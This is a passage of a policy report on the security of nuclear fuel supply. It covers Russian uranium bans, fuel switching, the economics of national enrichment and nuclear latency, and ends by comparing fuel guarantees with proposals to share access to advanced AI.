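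*H.R. 1042* limits U.S. imports of Russian LEU to 470 tonnes in 2025 and slightly less each year after that. American reactors need about 2,000 tonnes of LEU a year, so the limit is close to Russia's existing share. At 6.9 SWU per kilogram, 470 tonnes represents about 3.2 million SWU, almost exactly what the utilities bought from Russia in 2025. Until 2028, the ban therefore mainly gives utilities a deadline for changing supplier.

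The American ban on Russian uranium imports still caused trouble for buyers. In May 2024 Tenex, Rosatom's export company, sent its American customers a notice of force majeure, warning that events beyond its control might prevent delivery. World Nuclear News' *DOE unveils process for Russian LEU import waivers* reports that the notice gave them 60 days to obtain a waiver. According to S&P Global, Tenex said it might stop enriching uranium for customers who missed this deadline unless they guaranteed to pay whether or not they received a waiver. Centrus, an American company that resells Russian uranium, got a waiver in July for 2024 and 2025, but waited another year for one covering 2026 and 2027. The buyers' own government had interrupted this trade, whereas the fuel guarantees of the 2000s protected buyers against a supplier's government.

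Russia responded on 15 November 2024 by banning exports of enriched uranium to the United States or to American-registered buyers. It too allowed exceptions, through one-off licences (World Nuclear News, *Russia places 'tit-for-tat' ban on US uranium exports*). Three months later, a ship reportedly delivered 100 tonnes of enriched uranium to Baltimore (Gorchakov (2025), *Enriched Uranium Fuels Russia's War Machine. But the U.S. Still Imports It*). In October 2025 Russia extended its restriction to the end of 2027, when the American waivers also end.

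A shipment now needs permission from two governments, while Tarapur's fuel needed it from only one, but the trade continues because both governments want it to. In September 2026 President Trump signed a law that allows tariffs of up to 100% on large importers of Russian oil and gas but exempts low-enriched uranium for American reactors.

Even a strict ban might not remove Russian enrichment from the American market. OSW points out that China's imports of Russian enriched uranium reached a record in 2024, while its enriched uranium sales to the United States surged after several years without any. China could be using Russian material at home and exporting its own. This would comply with a ban on Russian uranium but leave Russia's sales much the same. The Biden administration opened an investigation into US imports from China in 2024.

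### A British ban and a European promise

Britain banned Russian uranium from 20 May 2026. According to Mehr News Agency's *UK bans imports of Russian uranium*, British companies may still handle it for reactors abroad that were running by that date.

The European Commission promised in May 2025 to propose a phase-out of Russian nuclear fuel. Metalnomist (2025) reported that it also planned to stop the Euratom Supply Agency from co-signing new Russian contracts, while honouring existing ones. By mid-August 2026 the Commission had still not made the proposal, and officials saw little political appetite for it, according to Abnett and Crellin's Reuters report, *EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments*. The officials expected opposition from France as well as Hungary and Slovakia. France runs no Russian-designed reactors, but it imported 39% of its enriched uranium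 from Russia in 2025.

In November the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said that Europe would not return to Russian energy whatever the outcome of peace talks (Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026)). But the EU has not yet stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel.

| Measure | Start | Main exceptions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US import ban | August 2024 | Waivers within yearly limits | Imports continue; waivers end on 1 January 2028 |
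| Russian export restriction | November 2024 | One-off licences | Extended to 31 December 2027 |
| UK import ban | May 2026 | Fuel for reactors abroad that were already running | In force |
| EU phase-out | Promised in May 2025 | Not yet defined | No ban in force |

### What stocks and contracts achieved

Most EU utilities could already buy from at least two suppliers in 2022, according to an EU policy document on EU Monitor. The obstacle to switching was the limited capacity of non-Russian enrichers.

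Stocks gave utilities time to change supplier. American utilities increased their holdings of enriched UF6 by 29% between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, their enriched UF6 and unused fuel assemblies together could supply their reactors for about 17 months at that year's loading rate. If only the Russian quarter of their supply had stopped, these stocks could on paper have filled the gap for more than five years. The real figure would be lower, because some of the uranium is always moving through fuel plants and one utility's stock does not help another that has none. European utilities have also been buying more material than they load.

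Long-term contracts limited the cost to buyers. Prices for conversion and enrichment almost tripled between February 2022 and December 2023, but the average price American utilities paid for enrichment rose only from $99.54 per SWU in 2021 to $108.70 in 2025. All their purchases in 2025 were under long-term contracts. A country ordering fuel for its first reactor in 2023 would not have had that protection.

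### How Ukraine replaced its assemblies

Russian-designed VVER reactors use hexagonal fuel assemblies, while most Western reactors use square ones. A new manufacturer therefore has to design assemblies specifically for a fairly small market. These must also work beside Russian ones for several years, because operators replace only part of the core at each refuelling. If the two types differ in how they bend or resist the flow of water, they can damage one another or jam during loading. Regulators have to be satisfied that the mixed core is safe.

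Ukraine began the work 22 years before the full-scale invasion, with American government funding. The first reactor to switch, South Ukraine 3, shows how long each stage could take:

1. In 2000 Ukraine and the United States agreed to develop alternative fuel, with the American company Westinghouse as the designer.
2. In 2005 the operator, Energoatom, loaded six test assemblies among the core's 163 and observed them over several years.
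3. Around 2010 it loaded the first commercial batch, of 42 assemblies.
4. In 2012 it found damaged Westinghouse assemblies at two reactors. The regulator stopped further loading while Westinghouse strengthened the design.
5. In 2015 Energoatom began loading the improved version.
6. In July 2018 the reactor started running on a core made entirely by Westinghouse.

Ukraine took thirteen years to go from test assemblies to a full core of Westinghouse fuel. By 2021 six of its fifteen reactors used some Westinghouse fuel, so when Ukraine stopped buying from Russia in 2022 it had a working alternative for its larger reactors. Its two smaller VVER-440 reactors needed a different assembly and ran on stored Russian fuel until Westinghouse's version was ready. The first of them loaded it in September 2023.

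Later customers could move faster because Ukraine had done much of the testing. Bulgaria signed a contract with Westinghouse in December 2022 and loaded the first batch at its Kozloduy 5 reactor in mid-2024, though replacing the full core takes several refuellings.

Two EU plants had earlier used Western fuel and given it up. Loviisa in Finland went back to Rosatom's fuel company, TVEL, after 2007, and Temelín in the Czech Republic did so in 2010 after its Westinghouse assemblies had bent in the core. Each decision made sense for the plant, but together they left Westinghouse with even fewer of the customers it needed to keep supplying VVER fuel, and by 2022 every VVER operator in the EU depended on a single supplier.

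### Hungary and Slovakia

The EU has 19 of these reactors, in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia. The Euratom Supply Agency found that all their operators had signed contracts for non-Russian fuel by the end of 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. After an operator signs, it can still take years before a reactor runs on a full core of the new fuel.

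Hungary and Slovakia are therefore preparing for the same change as their neighbours while resisting a deadline for it. Westinghouse has already supplied Slovakia, according to The Brussels Times' *Does record-breaking uranium imports from Russia reveal Europe's continued energy vulnerability?*. Hungary signed with the French manufacturer Framatome in 2024 and with Westinghouse in November 2025, but it is also adding two Russian reactors at its Paks power station. Construction officially began in February 2026, and a €10 billion Russian state loan covers 80% of the cost. Hungary's newly elected government may be tougher on Russia, according to RUSI, but it would still inherit the reactors and the debt.

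Some alternatives to Russian fuel may still depend on Russia. Framatome plans to make VVER assemblies at Lingen in Germany under a TVEL licence and with TVEL's technical help. The state of Lower Saxony approved this in July 2026 but generally barred Rosatom staff from the site. The environmental group BUND has sued to revoke the permit (Mukhina (2026), in *EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector*). The plan would create a second factory but leave Rosatom some influence over it. Even assemblies that Westinghouse designed itself may contain uranium enriched by Russia.

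### Fuel for reactors that do not exist yet

Many of the smaller reactors under development need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20% uranium-235. The higher enrichment allows a smaller core and longer runs between refuellings. In 2022 Russia was the only country selling HALEU commercially. That December TerraPower, an American reactor company, postponed its first plant, in Wyoming, by at least two years because it had planned to start it on Russian fuel.

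Buyers of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) could not turn to stocks or a second supplier, because hardly any existed. The Angarsk reserve and the IAEA bank hold no uranium enriched above 4.95%. Enrichers did not want to build HALEU plants until there were reactors to use the fuel, and reactor companies struggled to sell designs that had no fuel supply.

Governments have had to pay to break this deadlock. The American ban released $2.72 billion for domestic enrichment, including $700 million for HALEU, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act Unlocks $2.72 Billion for U.S. Uranium Market* (2024). Centrus started a demonstration line of 16 centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio, in October 2023 and had made about 900 kg of HALEU by mid-2025. Britain has given Urenco £196 million towards a plant at Capenhurst. So far the EU has only had a research project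 on building its own capacity, which the Euratom Supply Agency reports has just finished.

HALEU supplies will also be hard to guarantee. At the top of HALEU's enrichment range, most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade has already been done. Exporters therefore have more reason than usual to limit the number of plants that make it, which leaves a buyer with fewer alternatives if one supplier refuses.

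### Why rich importers are building plants at home

The main enrichment projects in Western countries are these:

| Company and site | Planned output | Funding | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco, Almelo, Netherlands | 1.5 million SWU a year more | Company investment | Complete in 2030 |
| Urenco, Eunice, New Mexico | 0.7 million SWU a year more | Company investment | Complete in 2027 |
| Orano, Tricastin, France | 2.5 million SWU a year more | About €1.7 billion | From 2028 |
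| Orano, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | New LEU plant | $900 million federal award towards the cost | Early 2030s |
| Centrus, Piketon, Ohio | LEU and HALEU | $900 million federal award for HALEU | From 2029 |
| Urenco, Capenhurst, UK | Up to 10 tonnes of HALEU a year | £196 million from the government | 2031 |

Urenco's LEU expansion comes to 2.5 million SWU a year, including a smaller addition at Gronau in Germany, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). Orano's expansion at Tricastin brings the total to 5 million. Russia sold American and EU utilities about 6 million SWU in 2025, so if demand did not grow, the two expansions would replace about five-sixths of that supply by around 2030. The American waivers end two years earlier.

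Enrichers can cover part of the gap by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. By the separative work formula, raising the tails' uranium-235 content from 0.25% to 0.30% cuts the enrichment work for a kilogram of 4.5% fuel by about a tenth, but takes about 11% more natural uranium. Boris Schucht, Urenco's chief executive, told Reuters that Western companies could adapt their operations to meet short-term demand if the EU banned Russian fuel.

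Schucht was less willing to build more plants in the EU without a decision. Russia has a lot of spare capacity, and uranium it can no longer sell to the United States might arrive in Europe just as a new Urenco plant opened. An enricher investing for decades needs some assurance that its customers will not return to a cheaper seller once the political mood changes. Schucht said the American and British governments had given that guidance but the EU had not.

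So much of the world's spare enrichment capacity was Russian that finding other sellers meant getting somebody to build new capacity. This helps explain why the United States, with more money and friendlier suppliers than almost any other importer, chose to subsidise plants on its own soil. Urenco's existing plant in New Mexico can supply only about a third of American needs, and the public money buys jobs and a domestic source of HALEU as well as security. Neither the United States nor Britain needed anybody's permission to enrich more.

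Bulgaria, Finland and Slovakia, which have also relied on Russian fuel, buy assemblies from Westinghouse and can get low-enriched uranium from Urenco or Orano, whose home governments are EU partners or close allies. A second supplier has been enough for them, and none has planned its own enrichment plant. However, Russia kept delivering fuel, which gave them years to arrange a second supplier.

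## Why do states enrich when buying fuel is cheaper and has usually been reliable?

*Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology* (Habib, Jain and colleagues, 2006), a Princeton workshop report, lists 28 countries, including Taiwan, with power reactors that needed enriched uranium in 2005. Eleven enriched it themselves. Seven of these had nuclear weapons, and their first enrichment plants served the military. Of the 21 countries without weapons, only Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands enriched uranium, and the other 17 bought enrichment abroad. The count has changed little since. Iran now has a power reactor as well as an enrichment programme, and Germany has closed its reactors but still hosts a Urenco plant.

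Most countries with reactors have therefore been content to import fuel. The few that built small enrichment plants have paid more for enrichment than the market price, and wanting a secure fuel supply is only one possible reason for building them.

### How often has withheld fuel stopped a reactor?

No working power reactor is known to have shut down because a government refused to supply fuel. This finding doesn't cover research reactors or unfinished power stations, which were the subject of most of Iran's and Brazil's complaints. Goldschmidt makes the claim only for states with comprehensive safeguards, a group that excludes India and Pakistan. But India's Tarapur reactors never stopped for lack of fuel either, and after Canada cut off supplies to Pakistan's Karachi reactor in 1976, Pakistan kept it running and learned to make the fuel.

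Under a looser definition that counts lost output, India qualifies twice, once at Tarapur and once when its natural-uranium reactors ran short of fuel in the 2000s. If late deliveries also count, Euratom and Japan also qualify in the 1970s.

The absence of reactor shutdowns makes fuel suppliers look more reliable than they were, because buyers worked to keep their reactors running. India's Tarapur nuclear plant kept running partly because the country rationed electricity. Some states also faced more risk than others, as supplier governments refused nuclear material to India, Pakistan and Iran.

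### What a small plant costs

In a 2008 study for the US Energy Department, *Economic and Non-Proliferation Policy Considerations of Uranium Enrichment in Brazil and Argentina*, Short, Weimar and colleagues estimated what enrichment would cost Brazil at different scales. Enrichment would cost $164 per SWU, in 2006 dollars, at a plant producing 114,000 SWU a year, roughly enough for one large reactor. The cost falls to $125 at 350,000 SWU, $80 at about 1.3 million and $64 at 3 million. Electricity costs about $10 per SWU at every size, and nearly all the saving comes from spreading capital and wages over more output.

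Larger enrichment plants still cost less per unit of output. A new American plant would cost $5.3 billion and one with twice the output $7.1 billion, according to a University of Wyoming study summarised by the Wyoming Liberty Group.

Habib and colleagues compared buying enrichment at $100 per SWU for twenty years with buying a sealed plant from Urenco. They assumed the plant would cost a fixed $300 million plus $300 for each SWU of annual capacity, all borrowed at 8%. The last column shows their totals divided by twenty.

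| Large reactors | Buying enrichment, 20 years | Own plant, 20 years | Difference per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $220 million | $930 million | Plant costs $35.5 million more |
| 4 | $880 million | $1,366 million | Plant costs $24.3 million more |
| 8 | $1,760 million | $1,938 million | Plant costs $8.9 million more |
| 10 | $2,200 million | $2,228 million | Plant costs $1.4 million more |
| 12 | $2,640 million | $2,527 million | Plant saves $5.6 million |
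| 20 | $4,400 million | $3,680 million | Plant saves $36 million |

The plant breaks even when it supplies just over ten 1,000-megawatt reactors. Urenco's experts similarly told the Princeton group that a plant smaller than about a million SWU a year made no economic sense. The group proposed a rule based on the break-even point, under which the world would accept a country's enrichment plant as legitimate only if the country had at least 10,000 megawatts of reactors. A government that wanted a plant for other reasons could then no longer justify it on economic grounds.

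The threshold depends heavily on the market price, however. With the other assumptions unchanged, break-even falls to between four and five reactors at $150 per SWU and rises to almost nineteen at $85. Prices have varied more than that, rising from $56 per SWU to a record $190 in the three years to January 2025, according to WISE Uranium Project's *Current Issues*, which cites the consultancy UxC. In 2025 dollars, the 350,000-SWU Brazilian plant would cost about $197 per SWU, only slightly above the record price. But American utilities paid far less than that under their long-term contracts.

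The estimates also assume that the centrifuges work. Japan's plant, with a capacity of 1.05 million SWU a year, was large enough to compete in theory, but in 1998 it reportedly produced at $150 per SWU when the market price was about $85. At full output, enriching at the plant would have cost $68 million a year more than importing. Nearly all its centrifuges later failed. A representative of a competing Western enrichment company called Japan's effort "a gold-plated centrifuge program whose costs were not under control".

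A country that develops its own enrichment machines must also pay for the research. José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian science minister, told the Princeton group that Brazil's programme had cost about $1.1 billion since the early 1980s. Spread over twenty years, that is $55 million a year, more than the extra cost of running the plant in any of these estimates except Japan's.

The size of a country's reactor fleet explains why most importers do not enrich. Of the 17 countries without nuclear weapons that did not enrich in 2005, only South Korea and Ukraine had more than 10,000 megawatts of reactors. Fleet size explains fewer of the decisions to enrich. Five of the enriching countries had more than 10,000 megawatts, and Britain and the Netherlands shared Urenco with Germany. China, India and Pakistan had less but had nuclear weapons. Only Brazil enriched on its own with a small fleet and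 no nuclear weapons, and Iran has since done the same.

### The price of insurance

A state might accept a loss on enrichment in exchange for a secure fuel supply. If the market price is $100, the yearly premium for one large reactor is about $7 million by Short's estimate and $35.5 million by the Princeton estimate. The estimates differ widely because Short and colleagues scaled their figures from Brazilian spending and wages, and spread the capital cost over thirty years. Either way, the premium is less than half a cent per kilowatt-hour. A state can therefore afford a plant as insurance even if it clearly loses money, so the plant's cost alone doesn't show that a government is lying about its motives.

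A state could get the same protection by stockpiling imported fuel. In *National Fuel Stockpiles* (*Arms Control Today*, 2008), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel developed fellow physicist Richard Garwin's suggestion that Iran store several years' worth. He estimated that a year's fuel for a large reactor would cost about $60 million, so a five-year stockpile would cost $300 million, about 8% of the reactor's construction cost. At 5% interest, holding it would cost $15 million a year, or 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, adding about 2% to the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant.

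He estimates that an idle reactor costs its owner at least $200 million a year in lost return on the investment. A five-year cutoff would therefore cost $1 billion, and a stock that prevented this loss would justify its cost of $15 million a year if the chance of such a cutoff exceeded 1.5% a year. Few utilities in friendly countries face a risk close to that, but Iran could reasonably have put its own risk above 1.5%.

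Swiss utilities, which did not fully trust the market, generally kept three to five years' worth of fuel, while American ones typically kept no more than a year's worth. Belgium, which got 55% of its electricity from reactors, signed contracts of different lengths with as many suppliers as possible and held stocks in various forms and places. Goldschmidt adds that a utility with its first reactor can hardly spread its purchases like this, so it needs a proportionally larger reserve of finished fuel.

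Von Hippel judged that the Swiss stocks and the Brazilian plant cost about the same per reactor, within large uncertainties. A larger fleet favours the plant, because every additional reactor needs its own stock while the plant's extra cost falls. On the Princeton figures, the two options cost about the same for two reactors, and the plant is cheaper for three or more. But a plant protects only the enrichment step, whereas a stock of finished fuel is ready to load.

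A stockpile of fuel eventually runs out, and a supplier may refuse to sell a state enough to build one. India's 1963 agreement limited how much fuel it could keep for Tarapur. Russia's contract with Iran reportedly provided, at American request, for fuel to arrive just before it was needed. Von Hippel attributed this to a fear that Iran would feed stored low-enriched uranium into its centrifuges, which could more than triple their output of uranium for weapons.

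### Four explanations

Habib and colleagues name several reasons why a state might decline a fuel guarantee and enrich anyway, including energy security, technological development, status and a latent weapons option. They fall into four explanations, which predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What the state would be expected to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a cutoff | Store fuel and find several suppliers first, then match any plant to its reactors | It enriches but leaves other steps to a single foreign supplier |
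| A weapons option | Keep enough capacity for weapons, whatever its reactors need | It never enriches beyond fuel grade and opens everything to inspectors |
| Status and sovereignty | Defend the right to enrich more firmly than the output | It accepts a permanent ban in return for cheap fuel |
| Domestic interests | Keep funding a plant through losses and breakdowns | It closes the plant when imports are cheaper |

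Fear of a cutoff has revived since Russia invaded Ukraine. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment plants to protect against supply shocks. Concern about status would explain the objection to a new class of "haves" and "have-nots", which Goodby, a former American diplomat, also reports.

Domestic interests are easy to overlook because governments seldom cite them as a reason to enrich. A navy, a state company or a research institute that has spent decades on centrifuges will lobby to keep them, and can use any of the other three arguments.

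### What research on latency adds

Nuclear latency is political scientists' term for the ability to make weapons material in a state that has not made a weapon. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) set out to measure it by identifying every known enrichment and reprocessing plant from 1939 to 2012. The published data cover 253 plants. For each, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* records its process, purpose and years of operation, and whether it had foreign help, served the military or might have been secret.

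By this count, 31 countries have had such a plant at some time. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark's *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022) compares them with the thirteen states that have ever had nuclear weapons, a number that seems to include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet warheads. Ten countries built their own weapons, so about two-thirds of the 31 never did. A plant on its own is therefore weak evidence that a state has decided to build a bomb. The data can't rule out that a state wanted to keep the option, because one that hedged successfully would also appear as having a plant but no weapons. The count also includes laboratories far too small to fuel a power reactor.

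The ability to build a nuclear weapon might also benefit a state that never builds one. Drawing on historical cases, Tristan Volpe argues in *Atomic Leverage* (2017) that a state is best able to win concessions by offering not to build a weapon when its capability is middling. A state with very little capability cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, and others will doubt that a state close to having one would keep a promise to stop.

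Mattiacci and colleagues argued that Washington has a reason to court some latent states because it is uncertain about their intentions. They tested this with event data, which are records of reported dealings between governments coded as friendly or hostile, and found a significant correlation between openly declared laboratory-scale plants and American cooperative overtures. The result suggests that a small, visible plant may bring diplomatic benefits unrelated to electricity. But the correlation could have another cause, because countries able to build such a plant were often industrial partners that Washington had other reasons to court.

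For an individual country, latency can also mean the time it would need to make a weapon. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a modelling study, applied this measure to South Korea and found that commercial enrichment would shorten the time more than either of two kinds of reprocessing. This finding about South Korea's capability does not show why it wants a plant.

### How the explanations fare

The scores below are rough judgments from each country's record.

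| | Fear of a cutoff | Weapons option | Status and sovereignty | Domestic interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Strong for its fuel purchases, weak for enrichment | Overtaken: it has weapons | Moderate | Moderate |
| Iran | Moderate, and weaker since Russia began fuelling Bushehr | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Brazil | Moderate | Strong until 1990, weak since | Strong | Strong |
| Japan | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
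| South Korea | Moderate | Unclear | Strong | Moderate |
| Importers that never enriched | Present in several | Mostly absent | Weak | Weak |

India has the best-documented grievance over fuel supply, yet it did not build an enrichment plant to supply Tarapur. It found other sellers, relied mainly on reactors that need no enrichment and later sought a fuel reserve. Its centrifuges near Mysore serve the military, mainly by making submarine fuel. Apart from enrichment, the country that suffered most from a cutoff reacted almost entirely as the first explanation predicts.

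**Iran** has justified its enrichment plant by plans for 20,000 megawatts of reactors. Its better-established uranium resources in 2007 were about 2,000 tonnes, enough to supply one large reactor for ten years, so a programme on that scale would have had to import uranium instead of fuel. Wood, Milazzo and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Energy Independence for Iran*, concluded that the nuclear programme would not achieve energy independence and might delay it by taking money from better projects. Vaez and Sadjadpour, in *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey*, put the cost at well over $100 billion in lost oil revenue and foreign investment, while the Bushehr reactor met 2% of the country's electricity needs. That is more than insurance against a fuel cutoff could plausibly be worth, although Iran did not choose most of the cost, which came largely from other countries' sanctions.

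**Brazil**'s motives are harder to classify. Cabrera-Palmer and Rothwell (2008), in *Why is Brazil enriching uranium?*, found that the Resende enrichment plant was unlikely to compete internationally but would assure fuel for Brazil's reactors. They estimated that enrichment there would cost $147 per SWU once the plant could supply both reactors, which it is still far from doing. Short and colleagues considered self-sufficiency a stronger motive than economics, and noted that Brazil kept its uranium mine open, probably with a subsidy, when Argentina closed its own because imports were cheaper. The Princeton group stressed prestige and the navy's submarine programme.

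Goldemberg defended the small plant at Resende in a 2007 comment for the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote that Brazil imported from Urenco under normal conditions and kept Resende as a "reserve" it could expand if needed, which satisfied national pride at small expense. The argument has some force, because expanding a working plant takes less time than developing one from scratch. But expanding Resende enough to replace a lost supplier would still take years, and Brazil would need stored fuel until then.

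Japan's reactor fleet was large enough to make enrichment reasonable. In 2005 the fleet had a capacity of 47,700 megawatts and needed over five million SWU a year, about a fifth of which Japan's enrichment plant could have supplied at full capacity. Japan has few energy resources, so it had reason to want even that much. But fear of a cutoff does not explain why it persisted with centrifuges that were so expensive and then failed. The industry and ministries behind the programme are a likelier reason. A weapons motive fits poorly, since inspectors monitor the plant and Japan has long held large amounts of separated plutonium without moving towards a bomb.

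South Korea had 14,300 megawatts of reactors in 2005 and would have passed the Princeton test, but it imported anyway and depended heavily on American supply. Some in its nuclear establishment were already thinking about enrichment in ten to twenty years, and twenty years later Seoul obtained American support for a process that may lead to it. PIR Center's *Nuclear Newcomers Club* notes that South Korea still has no uranium mines, enrichment plants or reprocessing plants, and that President Lee Jae-myung has said it has no plan for nuclear weapons. South Korea's long abstention owed much to American consent rights, so it doesn't prove that Seoul trusted the market.

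States that kept importing fuel are the best evidence that fear of a cutoff is not enough to make a state enrich. Buyers that feared a cutoff usually had cheaper options than enrichment, and most took them. Ukraine had 13,200 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2005 and relied on Russia for fuel. Habib and colleagues say Russia had used the price and availability of enrichment as leverage against Ukraine, but Ukraine looked for another fuel supplier and did not build centrifuges. Swiss utilities distrusted the market and bought more fuel in advance.

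### Telling fear from pretext

A government that fears a cutoff and one that wants a weapons option can build the same plant and give the same reasons for it. The one that wants weapons can be convincing because its complaints about suppliers are often true. Iran did lose its American fuel for the Tehran reactor, and would have lost it whether or not its leaders also wanted a bomb. Both motives can exist in one government, with an energy ministry worried about reactor fuel and a military faction interested in weapons. Von Hippel found it hard to believe that no important faction in Tehran saw enrichment as a "virtual" deterrent, a threat to start a secret weapons programme if anyone bombed the known plants.

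What a state buys and builds is better evidence of its motives than its explanations are. Habib and colleagues reason that any country is already free to store fuel, so one that pays for an enrichment plant and cites security as the reason must consider a stockpile inadequate. Such a country would hardly be satisfied by a guarantee that depends on fuel stored abroad. If it has never tried to stockpile fuel, its concern for security is doubtful. This inference fails where suppliers have prevented stockpiling, as they did to some extent with India and Iran.

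Comparing a plant's capacity with the needs of the country's reactors can also help show why the state enriches. The 5,060 old centrifuges that Iran kept under the 2015 deal could do about 4% of the enrichment that one large reactor needs each year, but starting from natural uranium, they could make one significant quantity of weapons material in about 14 months. However, a small plant may really be the first stage of a larger one, and a plant can be larger than a country's fuel needs without any military reason. In 2008 Argentina was planning to revive Pilcaniyeu with a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, while Short and colleagues put its needs at 5,000. Argentina's stated purpose was to preserve its rights in enrichment, which fits the status explanation better than the others.

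Secrecy is evidence that a state is not enriching to secure its fuel supply, but hiding equipment orders is weaker evidence than hiding nuclear material. A state that expects exporters to block its orders, as they blocked Brazil's, has an innocent reason to hide them. It has much less reason to hide nuclear material from the IAEA, whose approval it would need for most of the fuel guarantees on offer. Iran's enrichment to 60% is even harder to explain as insurance against a fuel cutoff.

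A state's response to a better fuel offer might be the most revealing test of why it enriches. Von Hippel did not expect a fuel stockpile to end Iran's enrichment while it feared an American attack, but he thought it might let Iran settle for a smaller plant and accept closer inspection. Offering one would at least have distinguished Iran's demand for fuel from its demand for centrifuges. Public accounts of the American offers of 2025 and 2026 mention free fuel and a shared plant, but no multi-year stock of fuel for Bushehr stored in Iran.

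## What does the nuclear record imply for promises of access to advanced AI?

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) offer states an exchange like the nuclear one, in which a state would accept limits on developing the most advanced systems and the leading countries and companies would share the benefits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, finds that such agreements use shared benefits to persuade states to join, but that many international bodies lack direct powers of enforcement. None of the AI proposals have been put into practice, so the nuclear cases are useful evidence of how recipients might fare. The political lessons apply well to AI, better than those that depend on the physical properties of fuel.

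### What states would give up and get

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, which produces a file of numbers called weights. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone with suitable chips can then run the model. Others keep the weights private, and customers send requests over the internet to computers the developer controls. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can afford to train the most capable models, known as "frontier" models.

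*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that leading states and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Some of this would be ordinary aid. The version closest to the nuclear exchange is a "Grand Bargain", in which a country would get access only if it took part in international safety arrangements. A country that believed the promise might gain more by cutting its own AI spending and taking its share of the benefits than by joining a risky race.

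*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop models and distribute them, and named the IAEA's fuel bank as a precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlined an agency modelled on the IAEA that would both promote access and monitor compliance. It also proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would let only compliant countries import the most advanced chips.

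The most restrictive plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Members could not train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The preamble includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI.

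| Proposal | What a state would accept | What it would get | Who would deliver it | How it could lose access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grand Bargain" (2025) | International safety rules | AI resources, access or money | Leading AI states and companies | A supplier breaks its promise or adds demands |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2023) | Stricter regulation, or limits on military AI | Use of the Collaborative's models | A partnership of governments and companies | It leaves the safety regime |
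| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (2024) | Monitored national regulation | Advanced chips | Chip-exporting states | It falls out of compliance |
| Draft superintelligence treaty (2025) | No large training runs, limits on research, monitored chips | Use of existing AI, possibly security and infrastructure | A coalition led by the United States and China | It stays outside the treaty |

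Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed many such plans and recommended a treaty under which a network of government institutes could pause development of models that posed unacceptable risks. They discussed incentives for joining but left global inequality outside their scope.

In most of these schemes, a state that broke the rules would lose access, just as nuclear suppliers have wanted to be able to withhold fuel. Dennis and colleagues also consider other kinds of cutoff, warning that a leading state could go back on its promise or threaten to withdraw a model unless a dependent country changed some policy. They call for "credible assurance mechanisms" but do not design one. The draft treaty includes a dispute procedure to limit unnecessary enforcement measures, which would help a member facing a false accusation but would not guarantee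 supply.

Nuclear suppliers wrote most of the fuel proposals of the 2000s, and AI developers have helped write the AI proposals. Five of the eleven people who wrote the Collaborative proposal worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the leading developers, and one of those five was a contractor.

### Would the promise survive a change of law?

The United States promised to fuel Tarapur in 1963, but a 1978 law prevented it from continuing. A promise of AI access would face the same risk. Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025 the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips, with Japan and the Netherlands helping to enforce the controls, and that American regulators had proposed conditions on exporting the weights of advanced models. A government could promise chips or weights in good faith and find a few years later that its own law forbade delivery. Remote access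 involves no shipment, so a government might end it simply by extending sanctions to cloud services.

Companies can change their commitments more easily than governments can. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap to go to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues cite press reports that it later planned to drop this arrangement to attract investment. The commitment concerned money, not access, but it came under pressure as the company needed more capital, which is also when a promise of access would matter most.

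Governments also have a poor record of keeping financial promises. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

### Who would qualify?

The IAEA fuel bank's rules excluded some of the countries most often refused fuel, including India. AI services already show a similar pattern. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 people in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria could not officially use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, three leading American services. At least one of the three also excluded Libya, Myanmar or Venezuela. These were companies' rules for ordinary customers, and the companies had broken no promise to those countries. But the rules suggest that any guarantee would exclude the governments most worried about exclusion from the start.

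Under the draft treaty, countries that did not join could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council. Recipient states that thought the IAEA's Board was too political would have little confidence in such a council.

A joint American-Chinese regime could also remove a protection that buyers have now. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the two countries significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. While they compete, a country refused by one may be able to turn to the other, much as India found other sellers of fuel for Tarapur. If the two agreed on whom to exclude, the world might be safer, but an excluded country would have no other supplier.

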